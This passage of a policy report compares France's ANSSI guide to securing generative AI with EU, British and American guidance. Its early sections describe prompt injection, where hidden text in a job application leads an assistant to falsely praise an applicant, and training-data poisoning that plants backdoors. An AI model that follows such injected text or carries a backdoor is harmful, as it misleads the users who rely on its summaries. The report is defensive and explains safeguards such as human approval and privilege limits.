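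None of these measures reliably prevents a false summary. The hidden text could tell the assistant to describe the applicant as outstanding, and Claire might then invite the person to an interview. The assistant would have taken no action that R9 or R27 could stop.

### Why filters cannot solve the problem

The difficulty lies in how language models process text, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

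A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions, Claire's question and the attacker's e-mail as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the e-mail as data or train the model to give priority to genuine instructions, and David C accepts that this makes attacks harder. But the model itself has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Lists of forbidden phrases are particularly weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The article advises readers to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

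Germany's BSI is similarly cautious in its guide on attacks that hide instructions in websites, e-mails or code files. It recommends filters and careful prompt design but says no single measure offers complete protection, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks and may force an attacker to make several attempts. David C recommends watching for failed calls to tools, which can reveal someone refining an attack. But the insurer should not give the assistant access to payroll on the assumption that a filter will catch every malicious e-mail. For the most important protection, the article recommends deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do regardless of what the model writes. If an organisation cannot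 tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to avoid using a language model for that task.

One such rule comes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. While the pay assistant reads a stranger's application, it would have no access to salaries or bank details, because the stranger has none. The attack then fails however well the attacker words it. But the rule would also "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as its author acknowledged in a remark quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

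### Human approval and AI agents

ANSSI wrote R9 and R27 mainly with chatbots and document assistants in mind. Agents are useful because they act without asking at every step, and they often work with web pages, e-mails and other content that their users do not control. *Les intelligences artificielles à l'heure de la vague agentique* (2026), a note from the French advisory council CIANum, describes how agents are already widening the range of tasks that people can entrust to AI. Campus Cyber's implementation guide excludes agents, although it briefly covers two AI systems that communicate with each other.

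R9 can still work fairly well after this change because it applies only to critical actions. ANSSI's examples include bank transactions, publishing content, creating privileged users and changing network components. Campus Cyber recommends listing such actions. An agent can do a lot of work without taking any of them. For example, it could collect documents, compare pay scales and prepare a hundred changes of bank details for Claire to approve.

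The quality of Claire's approval is a bigger problem. If she has to confirm a hundred changes every morning, she will soon click through them without checking. Approving the agent's plan at the beginning takes less time but offers little protection, since the agent may later read a malicious e-mail that changes what it does. The insurer should ask for approval immediately before each change. It should show Claire the old and new account numbers directly from the payroll software, because an attacker who controls the model can also influence its description of the change.

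R27 is harder to keep. It strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions based on uncontrolled input, and a complete ban would rule out most agents that read e-mail or browse the web. If actions are only limited, the insurer could let an agent file an application in the right folder after reading it, since a mistake would be easy to reverse, but block access to payroll and outgoing mail for the rest of that task. This is a less strict version of the rule that Willison and Bista discussed. R27 would then limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, which seems the most realistic way to preserve the recommendation.

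ANSSI and its German counterpart, BSI, have kept human control in their later advice. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) presents a paper the two agencies wrote together in 2025. Zero trust means that a system checks every request and trusts no user or component merely because it is inside the network. The paper recommends limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. A catalogue at Uniandes, a Colombian university, lists its subtitle as "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", which shows that the agencies had AI agents in mind.

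ANSSI's own guide to agents, "Securing an agentic AI system", dates from October 2026. It belongs to a series of short guides to key security practices, mainly for security managers, architects and other specialists. ANSSI may update these guides as the threat and the technology change. The title suggests that the agency now expects organisations to use agents and wants them to do so safely.

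## The guide's place in French and European policy and beside British and American guidance

The guide has no legal force of its own, so the insurer is free to ignore ANSSI's hosting advice. A ministry often has less choice. ANSSI tells French public administrations to apply rule R9 of the government's cloud policy to their AI systems. That rule concerns where the state may keep its data, and is separate from the guide's own R9, on critical automatic actions.

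The rule comes from the French government's *Doctrine « cloud au centre » sur l'usage de l'informatique en nuage* (2023), which applies to ministries and the bodies they supervise. They can use one of two clouds run by the interior and finance ministries, or a commercial one. For a commercial cloud, R9 sets two tests:

1. The data is particularly sensitive. This means secrets protected by law, such as medical, defence or business secrets, or data the state needs for its essential tasks.
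2. A breach would be likely to harm public order, public security, people's health and lives, or intellectual property.

If the data meets both tests, the ministry must choose a provider with the SecNumCloud qualification or a European equivalent, and foreign authorities must have no way to gain unauthorised access to the data. Otherwise, the ministry may use an unqualified provider, though data protection law still applies.

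If the health ministry fine-tuned a model on patients' files, the files would clearly meet both tests. Because ANSSI considers a model as sensitive as its training data, the model would need qualified hosting too, even if the ministry had deleted the files. R9 mentions only systems in production and in acceptance testing, the final check before launch, so it might not cover the training environment. But the guide also calls for suitable hosting in all three phases and stresses training in particular.

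A tourism chatbot trained on public brochures fails the first test, so the government's rule, R9, does not require a qualified cloud. The guide's R14 recommends one anyway, because anybody can use the chatbot. R14 is only advice, but it covers more systems than R9.

Parliament made the rule law on 21 May 2024, three weeks after ANSSI published the guide, through Article 31 of the SREN law on securing and regulating the digital space. According to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026), the implementing decree took effect on 17 April 2026 and named six more public bodies that must comply, including the digital health agency. In August 2026, an order from the prime minister made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds, as Boero (2026) reported in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*.

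Projects already under way can get more time. The 2023 circular allowed them up to 12 months after an acceptable service became available in France. The decree allows up to 18 months. Where no compliant French service exists, it allows a one-year exemption that the government can renew.

### Restricted data and ANSSI's qualifications

Other rules give legal force to parts of R34, the recommendation to keep sensitive data out of public AI tools. *Les données sensibles dans un environnement hybride* (2025), by Della Valle and Passani of CNIL and ANSSI, lists the main ones. Interministerial instruction 901 covers information marked *Diffusion Restreinte* (restricted), a level below classified. General instruction 1300 covers classified information, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. An official who pastes a classified note into a public chatbot therefore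 breaks the law as well as R34. ANSSI's separate advice on cloud hosting covers restricted systems and those of vital operators, but not classified systems.

The insurer's contracts and business plans fall outside most of these rules. Della Valle and Passani recommend listing the data an organization holds and rating its sensitivity by the human, legal, financial and operational harm a leak would cause. The insurer can use these ratings to decide for itself when to follow R14.

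ANSSI's qualifications also make the advice somewhat easier to enforce. The agency checks auditors (PASSI) and cloud providers (SecNumCloud) against published requirements, so a customer can require either qualification in a contract without having to define good security itself. The insurer could, for example, refuse a contractor's assistant until a PASSI-qualified firm has tested it. But neither qualification certifies the AI system itself.

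### The risk analysis and crisis exercise of February 2025

ANSSI next sought international agreement on the main risks. Its *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is a short risk analysis for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. ANSSI's website dates the document 7 February 2024, but the document itself is dated February 2025. Agencies from 18 other countries, including Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea, signed it, but no American agency did.

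The analysis keeps the guide's premise that AI systems face the same threats as other software, plus some of their own. It covers all AI systems, not only language models, and adds risks that the guide barely mentions. One is long-term dependence, which may leave an organisation's staff unable to take over when the system fails. The checklist also includes decommissioning, which is missing from the guide's life cycle. The agencies wrote that a poisoning attack through a training database takes significant effort. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents can be enough, so this assessment looks too reassuring, at least for simple backdoors.

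Some of the guide's firmest advice is weaker in the joint text. The guide says AI systems must not carry out critical actions automatically. The joint text's checklist only says to "limit" such use, and its guidelines for users, operators and developers recommend human validation "where necessary". The checklist includes the guide's advice on secure model formats and on a way of working without AI, but omits its advice on SecNumCloud and dedicated GPUs. These omissions don't prove that the other agencies object to those measures, since a joint text could hardly recommend a French qualification for use in Singapore.

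ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes a crisis exercise the agency held at Campus Cyber on 11 February 2025 to test how organisations might respond when prevention fails. About 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, from some 70 companies, worked through two scenarios in which attackers had compromised the AI supply chain. ANSSI organised the exercise because AI specialists and security specialists did not work together enough.

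The participants' advice adds to the guide mostly on what happens after an attack, which the guide covers only briefly. They wanted security warnings that data scientists can understand, monitoring for flaws in AI products, and a clear division of responsibility between suppliers and customers. For instance, if someone discovers a backdoor in the insurer's base model, the insurer needs to know which of its systems use that version and who at the supplier will investigate. Because the exercise was a discussion, it could reveal confusion about roles but could not test whether any technical measure works. Its recommendations summarise what participants said and do not commit them or the organisers.

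### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act is the closest binding equivalent to the guide. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, their security must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks on confidentiality.

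The guide has recommendations for each of these:

| Threat in Article 15 | Relevant recommendations |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | R4 on outside sources, R19 on integrity |
| Poisoned pre-trained components | R3 on libraries and modules, R20 on model files, R23 on audits |
| Inputs designed to cause errors | R23 on audits, R25 on filters |
| Attacks on confidentiality | R7 and R18 on training data, R25 on filters |

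The Act states the result a system must achieve and leaves the method open, whereas ANSSI recommends particular methods. Article 15 of the Act allows systems to keep learning after launch if the provider limits the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later training, while ANSSI's R21 advises against any retraining in production. The guide leaves performance to the business, but the Act requires providers to state their system's level of accuracy in its instructions for use.

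Article 15 applies mainly to providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk system or have it developed and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Organisations that only use such a system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning people to oversee it. High-risk uses include recruitment and pricing life and health insurance. An assistant that drafts claims letters is probably not high-risk. But if the insurer builds a version of Claire's assistant to evaluate job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to consider manipulation such as hidden text in an application.

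The insurer now has more time to prepare. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to secure them since August 2025.

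Following the guide does not prove compliance with Article 15. Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider can rely on a presumption of compliance if it follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Participants in the 2025 exercise also wanted security evaluations to use common standards. Until such a standard is available, the guide can help a provider choose and document its measures, but the provider must still show that they suit the risks of its system.

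### Three British and American texts

*Guidelines for secure AI system development* (November 2023) is the document most similar to ANSSI's guide. Britain's NCSC and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including ANSSI and Germany's BSI. The text is mainly for providers of AI systems, whether they build a model or use someone else's. It recommends that they take responsibility for their customers' security, for example by choosing safe default settings. In R35, ANSSI tells customers to check those settings themselves.

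The 2023 guidelines tell providers to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation, whereas ANSSI tells organisations to forbid dangerous formats such as pickle. ANSSI's rule is easier to enforce, but isolation also protects against malicious Python files that come with a model in a safe format, so the insurer would do well to use both.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* appeared on 15 April 2024, two weeks before ANSSI's guide. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but ANSSI did not sign it. It is for organisations that take AI systems developed by others and run them on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. It contains little on training and excludes organisations that only use a service run by someone else, whereas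 ANSSI covers the use of such services in R34 and R35. It is more specific than ANSSI's guide about protecting model weights from theft, and recommends keeping them in a separate, highly restricted zone or a hardware security module, a device built to protect secrets.

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, without foreign signatories. Its 13 principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and assign tasks to developers, system operators and those who control the data. Its provisions include secure disposal of models and data, and a published policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. The guide has no provision for such a policy. This omission matters for public chatbots, since outside researchers often find new ways to manipulate them.

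ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A supplier can therefore use much the same requirements in Britain and the EU. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives a supplier no presumption of compliance either.

| | ANSSI's guide | NCSC and CISA | NSA and partners | UK code and ETSI |
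|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations that build, host or use generative AI | Mainly providers of any AI system | Organisations running AI made by others | Developers, operators and data custodians |
| Life-cycle phases | Training, deployment, production | Design, development, deployment, operation | Deployment and operation | Design to end of life |
| Supply chain | Assess libraries and data; forbid pickle | Treat outside models as untrusted code | Inspect models before use; check hashes and signatures | Assess suppliers; justify poorly documented components |
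| Hosting | SecNumCloud for sensitive or critical uses in a public cloud | Secure, separate environments; no national qualification | Own premises or private cloud | Separate environments for development and tuning |
| Human approval | Required for critical actions | Restrict what the system can do | Human safeguard when deploying new versions | Build in human oversight |
| Legal status | Voluntary; separate hosting law for the state | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

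American guidance may become more binding through work at NIST. In August 2025, the institute proposed sets of security controls for AI, selected from its general catalogue, SP 800-53. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so binding American rules on AI could come through ordinary security controls, rather than through rules on hosting as in France. NIST planned separate sets for generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents, which would cover agents in much more detail than ANSSI's 2024 guide does.

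In December 2025, NIST also published a draft profile on AI for its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used plan for managing cyber risk. The draft covers securing AI systems, which is the guide's subject, as well as using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

### What is distinctively French

Most of the guide resembles British and American guidance. The main differences are that it is stricter about critical actions and favors dedicated hardware and qualified cloud hosting.

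Suppose the insurer wants its claims assistant to pay claims of up to €200 automatically. Under the 2023 guidelines, it could restrict payments to verified accounts, set a daily limit and add a fail-safe outside the AI system. ANSSI lists bank transactions among its examples of critical actions, so on a strict reading of R9 a person has to approve each payment. The British and American approach seems better here, because a firm limit keeps the possible loss small. R9 is the safer rule for changes to customers' bank details, where one error could divert a large sum.

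The difference on hardware is smaller. The NSA also recommends physical protection, but mainly for stored weights, whereas R16 concerns the GPUs that process the data. Campus Cyber found that large French companies had trouble obtaining enough GPUs to separate them fully, so the NSA's narrower measure may be more realistic for many organisations.

### The dispute over cloud hosting

Hosting is the most political of the three. An American provider may have to give American authorities data it controls, even if the servers are in France. The current version of ANSSI's requirements, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* 3.2 (2022), mainly added protection against non-European laws that can require such disclosure. Supporters of this protection also worry about losing access. In the written question *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*,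 Duby-Muller, a member of the National Assembly, warned that foreign governments could use digital infrastructure for political pressure.

The argument is particularly strong for AI because a model normally has to process readable data, whereas an organisation can encrypt stored files and keep the key away from its cloud provider. Special hardware can shield data during processing, but it adds complexity and another supplier to trust. A hospital that runs a model on patients' files therefore depends more on its provider than one that only stores encrypted backups.

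Critics object to the limited choice. During the debate on the SREN bill, the case for one amendment in the Assemblée nationale was that the market for trusted clouds was still too undeveloped to meet such a large need and that the duty would be a heavy constraint. This objection has since weakened. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reported two newly qualified services in September, and Free Pro's dedicated cloud followed in December, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (2026). But an AI project also needs GPUs and suitable models. If a developer offers its model only through its own service or an American cloud, an organisation that follows R14 has to choose another model.

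Public spending suggests that buyers still often prefer services that are not qualified. In its reply to Duby-Muller in March 2026, the government said that cloud purchases through UGAP, the main public purchasing body, rose from €52 million in 2024 to €84 million in 2025. Purchases of qualified services rose only from €20 million to €22 million, so their share fell from 38% to 26%. The figures do not show whether price, features or habit was the reason, and much of the data may not have needed qualified hosting. The figures also predate the decree and order of 2026.

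Cost is a particular problem for smaller organisations. Qualified providers must meet extra technical and legal requirements, and customers can expect to pay for some of that work. Moving an existing system is also expensive. A later bill would extend protection for sensitive data to cloud services bought by local authorities. Its first version excluded foreign laws from all public cloud contracts, but the Senate's law committee wanted a better balance with procurement law and tied the bill to Article 31, as a report of the Assemblée nationale explains.

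Sovereignty also involves more than legal protection. A government circular of 5 February 2026 defines digital sovereignty as immunity from foreign laws, the ability to replace a component, and French or European control of key technologies, according to Delsol Avocats' *The Lecornu Circular Of 5 February 2026 Reaffirms The Requirement For SecNumCloud* (2026). A qualified cloud that runs an American model on American GPUs may be immune from foreign laws, but its key technologies are hardly under French or European control.

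The risk of foreign access justifies considerable extra cost for patient files or state secrets. The case for SecNumCloud is much weaker where R14 recommends it only because a system has untrusted users. That risk is unrelated to foreign law, and another provider with equally strong isolation could address it. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act contains a certification scheme inspired by SecNumCloud. French law already accepts equivalent European certificates, so a sufficiently strict scheme would let ministries buy from more providers.
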